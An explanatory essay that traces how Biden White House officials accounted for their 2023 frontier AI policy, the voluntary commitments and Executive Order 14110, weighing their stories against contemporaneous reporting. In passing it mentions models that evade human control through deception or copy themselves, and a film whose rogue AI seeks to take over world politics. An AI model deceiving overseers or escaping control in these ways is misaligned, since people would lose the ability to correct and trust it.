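# How Biden administration officials have explained their frontier AI policy

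## What did the Biden White House do about frontier AI, and who has told the story since?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Joe Biden, president of the United States from January 2021 to January 2025, took two main steps to address it. In July 2023 his White House obtained safety promises from leading AI companies (the voluntary commitments, which had no legal force). On 30 October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order that, among other things, required developers of very large models to report to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

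The officials behind this policy have explained it to reporters, podcast hosts and university audiences, some while in office and some afterwards. They have said why they acted in 2023, why they had not acted earlier and why they went no further. One of them told a reporter that a *Mission: Impossible* film had given the president more to worry about. Officials made most of the decisions in private meetings, so there is often little evidence of their motives except their own word, though the events are easier to establish.

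### What happened, in order

- October 2022: the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for automated systems. In the same month the administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, the measures known as the chip controls.
- November 2022: OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT.
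- May 2023: Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- 21 July 2023: those four companies, with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made the voluntary commitments. The administration announced them in a fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September, and in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) officials described the promises as a "bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024.
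- 30 October 2023: Biden signed the order.
- 24 October 2024: Biden's national security adviser presented a national security memorandum on AI, a presidential directive that defense and intelligence officials had helped to write. The speech is Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked the order through his own Executive Order 14148, as a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. Later that month he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025).

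About five months passed between ChatGPT's release and the meeting with the four company heads. The commitments and the order followed within roughly six months of the meeting. Much of what officials have since explained concerns that uneven pace.

### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the official text released that July, contains eight promises by AI companies. The companies would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behavior, a practice known as red-teaming. The testers would check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, control physical systems or copy itself, and whether it was biased. The companies would share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments. They would guard unreleased model weights (the numbers produced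 by training and needed to run the model) against hackers and disloyal staff. They would reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop watermarks or other marks of origin for AI-made sound and images, and publish a report on capabilities and limits with each significant new model. The remaining two promises were looser. The companies would prioritize research on societal risks and apply frontier AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

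The July promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, and the text named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 for comparison. Those promises therefore didn't cover products already on the market. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out. The change was sensible, because a firm well behind the frontier might never have built a model that the July wording covered.

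The companies meant the promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and officials presented them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Nobody set up a way to check compliance, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. They scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%. The scores measure public evidence of compliance, so actual conduct may have been better. For example, a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about how it did so would score zero on weight security.

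### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers civil rights, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. It addresses frontier AI mainly in section 4.2, where Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from every company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

He defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's three examples are models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that automate powerful cyberattacks, and models that evade human control through deception. A model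 met the definition even if the finished product had safeguards.

That definition is hard to apply to a model that nobody has tested yet, and the order also set a numerical threshold. Until the Commerce Secretary worked out better technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. (An operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the total used in training is the usual measure of compute, the computing power that goes into a model.) For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

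A company above the threshold had to report its training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights and how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the location and total computing power of each cluster. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second within one fast-networked data center. At that rate, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days, but real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, so a few weeks is a better guess. The hardware rule therefore covered roughly the facilities where a company could train a reportable model without taking years.

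For these reports, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. He used a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to direct the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

Section 4.2 of Biden's order requires no license, sets no cap on training and gives the government no power to block a release. Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI, described this accurately in a June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network podcast (2024), saying, "It doesn't limit what they can develop." But he overstated the order, which he knew as well as almost anyone, when he added that the Defense Production Act let the government make sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests" and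 compelled them to hand over the results before release. The order required companies to report on tests but not to run them, and section 4.2 has no deadline tied to a release date. The difference is modest, because a company that must report its test results has a reason to run tests.

### The people who tell the story

Bruce Reed, deputy White House chief of staff, ran the AI work. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile from the week Biden signed the executive order on AI, is the fullest portrait of him. According to the profile, Biden and his chief of staff had charged Reed with developing the administration's AI strategy, and Reed led the creation of the order. He also chaired a meeting of senior officials on AI, scheduled for three times a week. Reed had been Biden's chief of staff during the vice presidency and had later advised Common Sense Media, a group critical of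 what social media companies do to children. He seldom talks to the press, but he gave two interviews for the profile and another to the Associated Press (AP), which reported on the signing in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023).

Jeff Zients was White House chief of staff in 2023, which made him Reed's superior. In his best-known comment on the policy, also in the AP report, he recalled Biden's instruction: "We can't move at a normal government pace."

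Two heads of OSTP were involved in the policy. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, led the office in 2022 and worked on the 73-page Blueprint under Reed's guidance. Arati Prabhakar, a regular at Reed's meetings, held the post by June 2023, when the president greeted her as his director at an event with AI experts in California (Biden, 2023, *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks*). Nelson can therefore speak first-hand about the Blueprint, and Prabhakar about the commitments and the order.

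Jake Sullivan was national security adviser for the whole term. The Wire China's interview *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) credits him in its introduction with a leading role in the administration's technology policy toward China, especially on semiconductors and AI. Buchanan was a professor at Georgetown University before he joined the White House in 2021. He became special adviser on AI in June 2023, a month after the meeting with the company heads.

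Other officials who took part are mentioned less often. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, ran the department that had to collect the reports required by the order. Elizabeth Kelly, whom Buchanan called "a key partner in the executive order," went on to lead the AI Safety Institute, the part of Raimondo's department that wrote guidance on testing models.

By late 2026 there were books as well. In *Inflection Point* (Wright, 2026), Thomas Wright, a senior member of Biden's National Security Council, gives an insider account of how the administration handled global crises. Biden's own memoir, *Promise Me, America*, came out on 17 November 2026. He did not do the usual round of interviews for it, and his former counselor Steve Ricchetti discussed the book on PBS News instead (*Biden releases memoir recounting his presidency and decision to drop out*, 2026). The AP's preview, *Joe Biden's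 White House memoir is an unapologetic defense of four years* (Barrow, 2026), highlights passages on the 2024 election, Israel, Afghanistan and the pandemic relief law. AI is not among the highlights, but they are one journalist's selection from 480 pages, so the memoir may still discuss it.

### In office and after

An in-office account is an explanation an official gave while serving in the administration, and a post-office account is one from after January 2025. The distinction matters because the two tend to be wrong in different ways.

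Officials in office speak soon after the events and among colleagues who remember them too, but they also speak for the president and are promoting his policy. The AP, for example, ran its interview with Reed on the day of the signing, when he was unlikely to list what the order lacked. After leaving government, officials can criticize the policy and admit regrets much more freely. But by then they know how things turned out, including that Trump revoked the order, which makes it hard to remember how uncertain the outcome once seemed.

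Former officials also discuss the administration's record while arguing about current AI issues. Sullivan has done so repeatedly, including in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* and at a Harvard forum in October 2026, when he was teaching at the university's Kennedy School. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that he put the American lead over China at about six months and warned against pursuing that lead at the expense of safety.

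The administration's account of its May 2023 meeting with the heads of AI companies shifted while Biden was still in office. In June 2023, Biden said that he and Harris had met them "to underscore their responsibility" for making products safe before release. In the profile of Reed that autumn, the companies were told to come back in a month with ideas for rules. By June 2024, Buchanan was describing the meeting as being about "the need for voluntary commitments". All three descriptions could be true, but with each retelling the meeting looks more like the first step in a plan, and it may not have felt like one at the time.

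Some documents contain both a record of current events and an account of earlier ones. The July 2023 fact sheet was written at the time of the events, so it is good evidence of what seven companies agreed to that day. It also opens with the claim that the administration had "moved with urgency" on AI since taking office. That is the administration's own account, given while in office, of the previous two and a half years, and it needs checking like any other account.

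### Four tests

Four questions help in deciding how much weight an account can bear.

1. When did the official tell the story? What matters is whether it was in office or after, and how long after the event.
2. Was the official there? Zients quoted an instruction that Biden gave to him. Buchanan later repeated much the same line as something "the president and his staff, Jeff Zients and the likes" had said early on. That is one witness and an echo.
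3. Do documents from the time bear the story out? When critics called the voluntary commitments toothless, officials answered, according to the profile of Reed, that this was what was possible in a month. The meeting took place in May and the announcement on 21 July, so they had at least seven weeks.
4. What does the official gain from it? Reviewers of Biden's memoir, whose verdicts Shoaib (2026), in *Joe Biden's book called out over lack of accountability*, collected, mostly complained that he defends his record and reflects on it very little. A flattering story can still be true, but it needs support from somebody with less at stake. An admission that costs the teller something needs less.

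## How do officials explain the turn of 2023?

Officials usually begin their account with a laptop in the Oval Office in the spring of 2023. They then describe a meeting with company heads in May, a summer of bargaining and drafting, and a final review with Biden four days before he signed the order. They gave parts of this account to different interviewers over about three years. They mostly agree on what happened but give different reasons for it.

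### The Oval Office demonstration

Arati Prabhakar, the head of OSTP, gave the fullest version to the journalist Steven Levy in an interview that WIRED published on 1 May 2024. She and her colleagues opened ChatGPT on a laptop and asked it about *New Jersey v. Delaware*, a Supreme Court case about rights to the Delaware River. Biden had recently joked, when he gave Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts, that the case entitled his home state to a share of the singer. The team asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader, and its answer began "OK, kiddo". They then asked for a legal brief, followed by a song about the case in Springsteen's style. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, sitting behind the president's desk.

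Prabhakar remembers Biden's reaction as "Wow, I can't believe it could do that." In TIME's *Arati Prabhakar*, a short profile from later in 2024, she recalled that he then asked how people would use the technology, what other countries were doing and what the risks were.

Jeremy Diamond had already described the scene for CNN on 20 June 2023, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*. In his version, an aide typed prompts for a summary of the ruling and a Springsteen song. Zients and Reed were in the room with Prabhakar, and the meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs. Diamond reported the Springsteen song ten months before Levy's interview appeared, so Prabhakar did not add it later to improve the story.

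Levy dates the demonstration to March 2023, but Diamond dates it to early April. A White House official also told ABC News that it took place in April, according to *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). The Springsteen ceremony took place on 21 March, so a March demonstration would have to fall in the last ten days of the month. Early April seems more likely, because Diamond was writing within three months of the event.

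According to Diamond, Biden ended the meeting by reminding his aides that AI should be a top priority, which people in the West Wing had understood for weeks. So the demonstration can't have started the work. Prabhakar told Levy that Biden already knew about AI and that the main thing to change in that period was "his sense of urgency". TIME went further, suggesting that the order might not have happened without her.

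The account of the scene has also gained details since it was first told. The official who spoke to Landers and Barr in November 2023 said that Biden's April lesson included deepfakes (AI-made videos that imitate a real person) of Biden himself. Neither Diamond nor Prabhakar mentions the videos. Prabhakar does speak of "demonstrations" in the plural, so the official may have merged two occasions. Biden did see a deepfake of himself at some point, because he talked about it when he signed the order. Buchanan, recalling that speech on the Washington AI Network podcast, said Biden hadn't been able to tell the difference and had found it "a catalyzing thing".

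### From the May meeting to the commitments

By June 2023, Diamond reported, senior officials had been meeting about AI two or three times a week since earlier that spring, under the direction of the chief of staff's office. AI also came up regularly at the Saturday strategy sessions of Biden's closest advisers. According to Politico Magazine's November 2023 profile of Reed, his AI meetings were scheduled three times a week. The figures are close, and Diamond got his before the administration had an executive order to celebrate.

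The same profile describes Reed's meeting with Tristan Harris and some of his colleagues. Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, was well known for arguing that social media companies profit by capturing people's attention, and in early 2023 he was warning that AI companies had begun a similar race. Reed had advised Common Sense Media for years, so he was probably easy to persuade. The meeting may have sharpened a view he already held, but Diamond and the ABC reporters don't mention it, and nobody has shown that it changed any decision.

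On 4 May the four company heads came to the White House. Biden dropped in and, according to Diamond, told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". The Politico profile adds that officials instructed them to return with ideas within a month. Biden's posts from that day, reproduced in Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks*, are about innovating responsibly and protecting people's rights and safety, and don't mention a deadline.

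That silence isn't strong evidence against the instruction, since presidents don't usually publish their staff's demands. Later events fit the instruction reasonably well. On 20 June, within seven weeks of the meeting, a senior official told Diamond that leading companies had worked out privacy and safety commitments with the White House and would probably announce them the following month. The announcement came on 21 July, eleven weeks after the meeting. The official also promised "appropriate methods" to make the companies keep their word. The commitments included no such methods, but Buchanan later pointed to the order's compulsory reporting as the way to hold companies accountable for their safety tests.

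In Sidecar's podcast *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, recorded in late 2025 or later, Reed explained why rival companies needed the White House's help to make safety promises. Competitors who agree on common practices can break antitrust law, but the administration could bring them together. As Reed put it, "we were the table they could gather around". This explains why the commitments came out as a single list of eight promises instead of a separate list from each company.

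Accounts differ on how much persuasion the companies needed. Axios' *Scoop* (2024), published in the last weeks of Biden's term, reports that Zients and Reed worked to convince companies to sign. Reed described the companies as "eager" on the Sidecar podcast. He went further in May 2026, in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026), saying that the companies had voluntarily agreed to all the guardrails on frontier models because testing before release made sense to them.

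Both descriptions could be right. Company heads were publicly asking for rules that spring. Keegan (2023), in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address*, recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress in May to regulate AI. But a company can want rules in general and still resist particular ones, and the final promises left out every model already on the market. The officials' circumstances also changed. In 2024, saying that they had persuaded the companies made Biden's aides look effective. By 2026, Reed was running a testing institute that needed the companies' cooperation and took money from some of them, and saying that the companies had been willing suited that work better.

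### Drafting the order

The order took longer than the commitments. In June officials told Diamond to expect several policy actions over the summer, including executive orders. They were listing existing regulations that could apply to AI and looking for gaps where agencies would need new ones. They also had two earlier documents to build on, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a framework for managing AI risks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. The major order did not come until 30 October.

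Even so, the administration moved quickly, issuing an order of some 20,000 words about seven months after the demonstration. The European Union had by then spent more than two years on its AI law, although many more people have to agree to a law than to an order.

Zients is the main source for the idea that the White House moved faster than "normal government pace". He first described the urgency as his own view and later credited it to Biden. On 20 June he told Diamond, "You've got to measure time in weeks." He feared that the technology would leapfrog anything the government did slowly, and he wanted to "pull every lever we have". On 21 July he talked to Axios (2023) about "pulling every lever". On the morning of the signing, Boak and O'Brien (2023) quoted him in *Biden signing new AI order*, an early version of their AP report, saying that Biden had told his staff to move as fast as the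 technology or faster. Four days later Zients said in a statement to ABC News that Biden had "directed his team to move fast and pull every lever".

Perhaps Biden said something like this at the start and Zients repeated it all summer. But a chief of staff has good reason to credit the president, and one senior official told Diamond that Zients himself was an "accelerator" of the AI work. Zients had become chief of staff in February 2023, just as ChatGPT was becoming famous. The evidence doesn't settle which of the two men pushed for speed. However, in the ABC story that carries Zients's statement, a White House official says Biden told his advisers to take the time they needed.

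Reed and Prabhakar explain the order's length differently. Prabhakar told Levy that the White House made it broad deliberately, because AI poses many kinds of risk, to information, safety, civil rights, privacy and jobs, and these reach different people at different times. Reed, who believes it is the longest executive order in American history, called the process "quite a scramble" on the Sidecar podcast. He attributed part of the length to Cabinet members who were so enthusiastic about AI that each wanted their own department to do what it could. Either explanation would have led to much the same document, so the text doesn't help decide between them. Reed's account is less flattering, which counts slightly in its favor.

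According to the Politico profile, someone at a Cabinet session asked ChatGPT for a bioweapon. Boak and O'Brien confirm that the Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and Landers and Barr report that at a meeting shortly before the signing, Biden urged its members to work together on recommendations. Neither report mentions the prompt. Typing such a request proves little about the danger. Experts need careful tests to judge whether the answer would help someone who couldn't otherwise make a weapon, and section 4.2 of the order required companies to report such tests, among other things.

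An aide to Barack Obama and a White House official told Landers and Barr that the former president had helped draft the policy. According to the aide, Obama met AI industry leaders and pressed them on national security, bias and discrimination. He also consulted academics and advocacy groups and met congressional leaders, including Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* adds that Biden first asked for Obama's help by phone in June 2023 and had lunch with him later that month. At Biden's request, Obama then joined several conversations with Zients, Reed and Sullivan.

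The activities that the aides listed for ABC were advice and persuasion, not writing or editing the order, so "helped draft" is probably too strong. Zients did say on the record that Obama's advice had been "critical", but the White House official added that Biden was involved throughout. Neither Prabhakar in her interviews nor Reed in his podcast account gives Obama any role in the order. Biden asked for Obama's help in June, so his involvement can't explain why the White House turned to AI in the spring, though it may have affected what the White House did afterwards.

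Biden's final review took place in the Oval Office on Thursday 26 October. Boak and O'Brien report that the meeting was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in the same week as a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas and the choice of a new House speaker. They offer this as a sign of Biden's interest, and it probably is one, but it doesn't show how closely he examined the text. Reading its 20,000 words aloud would take over two hours, so the group must have gone through selected points.

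| Event | Who told it | Date told | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT demonstration | Prabhakar | May 2024 and later that year | Strong: Diamond described it in June 2023. The month is in dispute. |
| Reed's meeting with Tristan Harris | Politico Magazine's profile of Reed | November 2023 | None in the CNN, AP or ABC reports |
| Instruction to company heads to return in a month | The same profile | November 2023 | Indirect: commitments were in preparation by 20 June |
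| AI meetings three times a week | The same profile | November 2023 | Strong: Diamond had "two to three" in June 2023 |
| Bioweapon prompt at a Cabinet session | The same profile | November 2023 | Partial: Boak and O'Brien confirm two Cabinet discussions of AI, but not the prompt |
| "Normal government pace" | Zients, quoting Biden | October 2023 | Weak: Buchanan repeated it in 2024 |
| Obama's help | An Obama aide, a White House official and Zients | November 2023 | Partial: the Washington Examiner has similar details, but nobody describes him drafting |
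| Final review of 70 minutes | Boak and O'Brien, naming no source | October 2023 | None in the CNN or ABC reports |

### The causes they name

Nearly all officials begin their explanations with ChatGPT. Prabhakar told Hendrix (2024), in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, that AI was already in people's lives, but that chatbots and image generators had put it "right smack in front of us". She said Biden and the vice president really turned their attention to AI in the spring of 2023.

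Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a researcher at Brown University, is a better source on this point than any serving official, because he knew OSTP from working there until the summer of 2022 but had no part in the decisions of 2023 to defend. He thought people who followed AI closely had been worried for some time, and that ChatGPT served to "democratize the fear". After that, he told Diamond, Congress and the White House both greatly stepped up their work. A member of the government's AI advisory committee told Diamond that their answers about the administration's efforts would have been very different six months earlier. ChatGPT is the best-supported explanation of the timing, though it is slightly embarrassing for the White House, since it means that officials sped up when the public became alarmed.

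Officials have most consistently cited the failure to govern social media. Diamond reported in June 2023 that it was on their minds, as did a CNBC story from the same day, which appears in a press round-up kept by the American Presidency Project. In October, Boak and O'Brien reported that Biden himself believed government had acted too late on social media and that young Americans' mental health had suffered as a result. In June 2024 the education secretary, Miguel Cardona, made a similar argument at a conference that Prabhakar hosted. Reed was still making it in 2026, when he told Hendrix that "we're in the process of making the same mistake" with AI.

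Officials gave this explanation before, during and after the events with so little variation that it is probably sincere. But they had already drawn this lesson from social media by 2021 and 2022, so it can't account for the sudden change in 2023. It does explain why they were receptive once ChatGPT arrived. The lesson also gave them little guidance about what to do. Someone who takes it seriously will want to act early and will perhaps think first of children, yet on schools the order mainly gave the education secretary a year to produce guidance.

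Deepfakes and cloned voices are mainly Reed's subject. He told Boak and O'Brien that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and had learned that software could turn three seconds of somebody's voice into a fake conversation. He worried that an older person might get a call from a criminal who sounded exactly like a relative. The *Mission: Impossible* anecdote comes from the same interview. After leaving office, Reed said more strongly on the Sidecar podcast that deepfakes "scared the heck out of him", because governments and societies depend on trust. Reed's two accounts agree, and Buchanan's memory of the signing speech supports them.

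Reed has since admitted on the podcast that AI-assisted fraud "isn't happening on the scale that I anticipated", even though it looks easy to do. By June 2024 Prabhakar had concluded that the first harm on a massive scale was instead fake nude pictures, mostly of women and girls. She told Hendrix that image generators had made them trivially easy to produce.

Officials cite Congress as the reason for using an executive order. Senior officials told Diamond in June 2023 that some problems, including parts of the core technology, would need new laws, but that they could start without them. Zients told Axios in July that Biden would ask Congress for more authority and resources. Several bills were in progress then, and the officials spoke as if they were getting a head start on legislation. The explanation that Congress couldn't legislate came later, though in 2023 officials may well have already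 expected Congress to fail. Buchanan recalled in June 2024 that Biden had met four leading senators the day after the signing, and that the mood was unusually cooperative. He attributed the lack of new laws since then to the fights over Ukraine funding, the government's budget and the speakership, and to the coming election.

### Who stands at the center

Each of these causes is cited by someone whose job gave them a reason to notice it. Prabhakar, a physicist who had been teaching senior officials about AI, describes the president learning what the technology can do. Zients, who ran the staff, talks about speed. Reed, who came from a group that campaigns on children and technology, talks about trust, social media and young people. Obama's aide describes Obama's phone calls and meetings.

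Vanity explains part of this, but people also remember best the meetings they attended. A science adviser who demonstrated a chatbot to the president will remember that day better than somebody else's negotiation with Google. Journalists and employers also emphasize one person's role, because a profile focuses on one person. TIME portrayed Prabhakar as nearly indispensable, which she hadn't claimed herself. Common Sense Media's announcement of Reed's new job, *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*, credits him with leading the effort that produced both the commitments and the order. Reed was more modest on the Sidecar podcast, where he began by saying he wasn't a tech expert.

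The officials' competing explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages. ChatGPT's release explains the timing. The memory of social media and the fear of deepfakes help explain why Biden and Reed responded so strongly, and Zients's management helps explain the pace. Together, these accounts plausibly explain why the White House acted in 2023, but they explain less clearly why it chose these particular rules.

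### Present harms and future dangers

In 2023, people who worried about AI disagreed about which harms to focus on. Labor and civil rights groups wanted the government to deal with harms that were already happening. Boak and O'Brien report that these groups put significant pressure on the White House, citing the example of facial recognition, which works less well for some racial groups and has contributed to mistaken arrests. Others, including leaders of the AI industry, warned of catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale through misuse or loss of human control. Some of them spoke of human extinction. Each camp tended to suspect the other of distracting from the real problem.

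Reed told Politico Magazine in 2023 that present harms and future dangers both deserved attention. He has more or less kept to that position, though he leans toward present harms. On the Sidecar podcast he called chemical and biological weapons, targeted pandemics and faster cyberattacks "theoretical downsides" that people could lose sleep over if they wanted to. In the near term he worried more that people would repeat with AI what they had done with social media. In May 2026 he told Hendrix that the national safety institutes were doing very good work on security and existential risks, but that he was starting his own institute because none of them studied immediate harms to children. He added that the Trump administration had recently seen how large the security problems were because of Claude Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic.

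The practical argument for this position is that the two kinds of risk mostly fall to different parts of government, so work on one needn't hold up work on the other. The Justice Department can pursue discrimination while the Commerce Department collects reports on large models. The objection is that some resources can't be divided so easily, such as the president's time, the attention of a small White House staff and the goodwill of companies. Under pressure, officials have to decide which risk gets the strongest measures.

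The stories are mostly about the present, with fake pictures, a cloned voice on the telephone, bad poetry and teenagers harmed by social media. The main exceptions are the bioweapon prompt and the film. The order's text is more mixed. More of its topics concern present harms, with separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, but the safety section comes first, as it did in the White House fact sheet that Keegan annotated. Three months later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) again listed safety and security first. An official told reporters before the signing that the safety and security items had the earliest deadlines.

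The difference is greatest in what Biden required of private companies. In section 4.2 he required them to report on the most powerful models, because of stated concerns about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. By Reed's account, deepfakes frightened Biden most, but in section 4.5 he told the Commerce Secretary to report within 240 days on ways to label and detect AI-made content, and then to write guidance. Buchanan conceded in 2024 that the government had no authority to make companies use watermarks. On telephone scams, Biden could only encourage the Federal Communications Commission, an independent agency, to consider acting against unwanted calls that AI makes worse.

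Legal powers explain much of this. Biden based the reporting rules on a national defense law, which suits weapons far better than fake phone calls. Fraud and discrimination were already illegal, as Prabhakar pointed out to Levy, so the government could enforce existing laws against many present harms. Reed said on the Sidecar podcast that an executive order can't do anything the president lacks the authority to do. The strength of a provision therefore doesn't reliably show how much Biden cared about the problem.

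Neither the legal powers nor the picture of a dog behind a desk explains where the order's technical content came from, such as the reporting threshold measured in training operations and the stricter one for biological models. Somebody involved in the drafting already thought about AI risk in terms of compute and weapons. Reed came closest to mentioning such people when he credited the order to "a couple of great people who were really driving the bus", but he didn't name them.

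## Did a Mission: Impossible film influence the executive order?

In October 2023, Bruce Reed told Boak and O'Brien of the Associated Press about several things that had alarmed Biden about AI. Other journalists were most interested in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, which Reed and Biden had watched together at Camp David, the presidential retreat. "If he hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, Reed said, the president "saw plenty more to worry about". Within days, other outlets were reporting that the film had helped inspire the order.

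The film almost certainly wasn't the reason for the order, because White House officials were already planning executive orders on AI before the film opened. It may have added to Biden's worries while his staff were drafting the order. That is all Reed claimed, and a single sentence from one aide is weak evidence even for that.

### What Reed told the AP

"If he hadn't already been concerned" commonly means that someone was already concerned, so Reed was describing the film as adding to a worry Biden already had. He mentioned no decision that resulted from the screening and quoted nothing Biden said about it. Reed was there, so he is a good witness that the screening took place, but his account of what Biden thought of the film is only an impression.

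Boak and O'Brien mention the film late in their account of how Biden learned about AI. They first cover the long final review, the meetings of his Cabinet and his science advisory council, and his questions to tech executives and civil society groups, and then the fake pictures and cloned voices. They introduce the film by saying that AI was "seemingly inescapable" for Biden, who had "relaxed" by watching it, apparently to show that he encountered the subject even on a weekend off.

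The early version of their story, *Biden signing new AI order*, which Fortune published at 6:11 on the morning of the signing, describes even more before it mentions the film. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist had told Biden how AI might help explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist had shown him how it could model extreme floods. At a San Francisco hotel in June, he had told civil society advocates to take as long as they needed. Boak and O'Brien also wrote that Biden had made labeling AI content a priority because of the possibility of fake images and sounds.

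The version that PBS carried that evening omits all of these passages but keeps the reference to the film. News agencies routinely shorten their stories during the day, so the cuts are no reason to suspect a motive. But they removed the sentence about deepfakes, in which the reporters most clearly traced a policy to something Biden had seen.

The film's villain is a rogue, sentient AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. According to The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission*, the Entity then tries to take over world politics by manipulating digital information. The article also notes that the film includes a cloned voice. A viewer could therefore worry about losing control of AI, about fakes, or about both. Reed didn't say which of these had struck Biden.

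### How the claim grew

One of the boldest retellings appeared in The Western Journal, a conservative site, on the day of the signing. In a commentary titled *Is Biden's Monday Executive Order Influenced by Something He Saw in Newest*, Bryan Chai wrote that Biden was "absolutely influenced by the film — Reed himself said so". Chai also credited Reed with bringing up the submarine scene, though Boak and O'Brien had described it in their own words.

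Fortune carried the AP story on 30 October. Two days later it published its own article, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, in which Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign. Further down, they noted that the order had been months in the making and that it was unclear when he had seen the film, which leaves little support for the "key factor" in the headline.

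*Biden's AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission* (Kilander, 2023), published by the Independent on 2 November, follows the AP's text closely, though the verb in its title is stronger. That week the A.V. Club, an entertainment site, went further with a headline about Biden starting to take AI seriously, but its article conceded that "it wasn't exclusively the movie" that had convinced him. Blaze News' *Villain in action movie helped prompt Joe Biden's latest executive order* added that the screening had made Biden more determined to issue the order. In his remark about the film, Reed had mentioned neither the order nor Biden's determination.

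In their retellings, Blaze News, The A.V. Club and GameSpot also misidentified Reed as the White House chief of staff, which was Zients's job. GameSpot was otherwise fairly careful, and its headline, that the film "increased" Biden's worries about AI, is a reasonable paraphrase of what Reed said.

Millard, a writer for InsideSources, wrote about the story after Vice President Harris's speech at Britain's AI summit that week. He opened by suggesting that the order might be the "only presidential executive order ever inspired by Tom Cruise". He added that the film had reportedly left the president shaken, and cited Reed's sentence as support.

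None of these writers cited a second source for the film's effect, and all of them printed Reed's sentence, which let readers compare it with the headline. Each writer started from the same quotation and decided how much to add, so the claim didn't grow gradually like a rumor repeated from memory.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner criticized the coverage that same week in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*. He was open to the idea that popular culture can inform policy, since he teaches a course that covers it and had written a book that uses zombies to explain theories of international relations. He thought the AP story was good reporting and that it showed the film's role to be "modest at best".

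According to Drezner, the AP reporters had good reason to include the film, since an official had discussed it on the record and most readers know more about *Mission: Impossible* than about AI. He says other outlets then built whole stories on that detail because it was entertaining. Their headlines, written to attract search traffic, named the president and the film but left out the months of meetings. Once people shared those headlines on social media, the anecdote became what Drezner calls a "stylized fact", a simplified claim that people repeat as generally true. He says it isn't entirely wrong but vastly overstates the film's influence.

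Drezner lists six headlines and slightly overstates the case by saying they all suggest that the film inspired the order. IGN's headline said Biden "Is More Worried About AI After Watching" the film, which is roughly what Reed said. Entertainment Weekly's said Biden signed the order "after watching" it, which is true but suggests that the film was a cause. The dates flatly contradict only The A.V. Club's headline.

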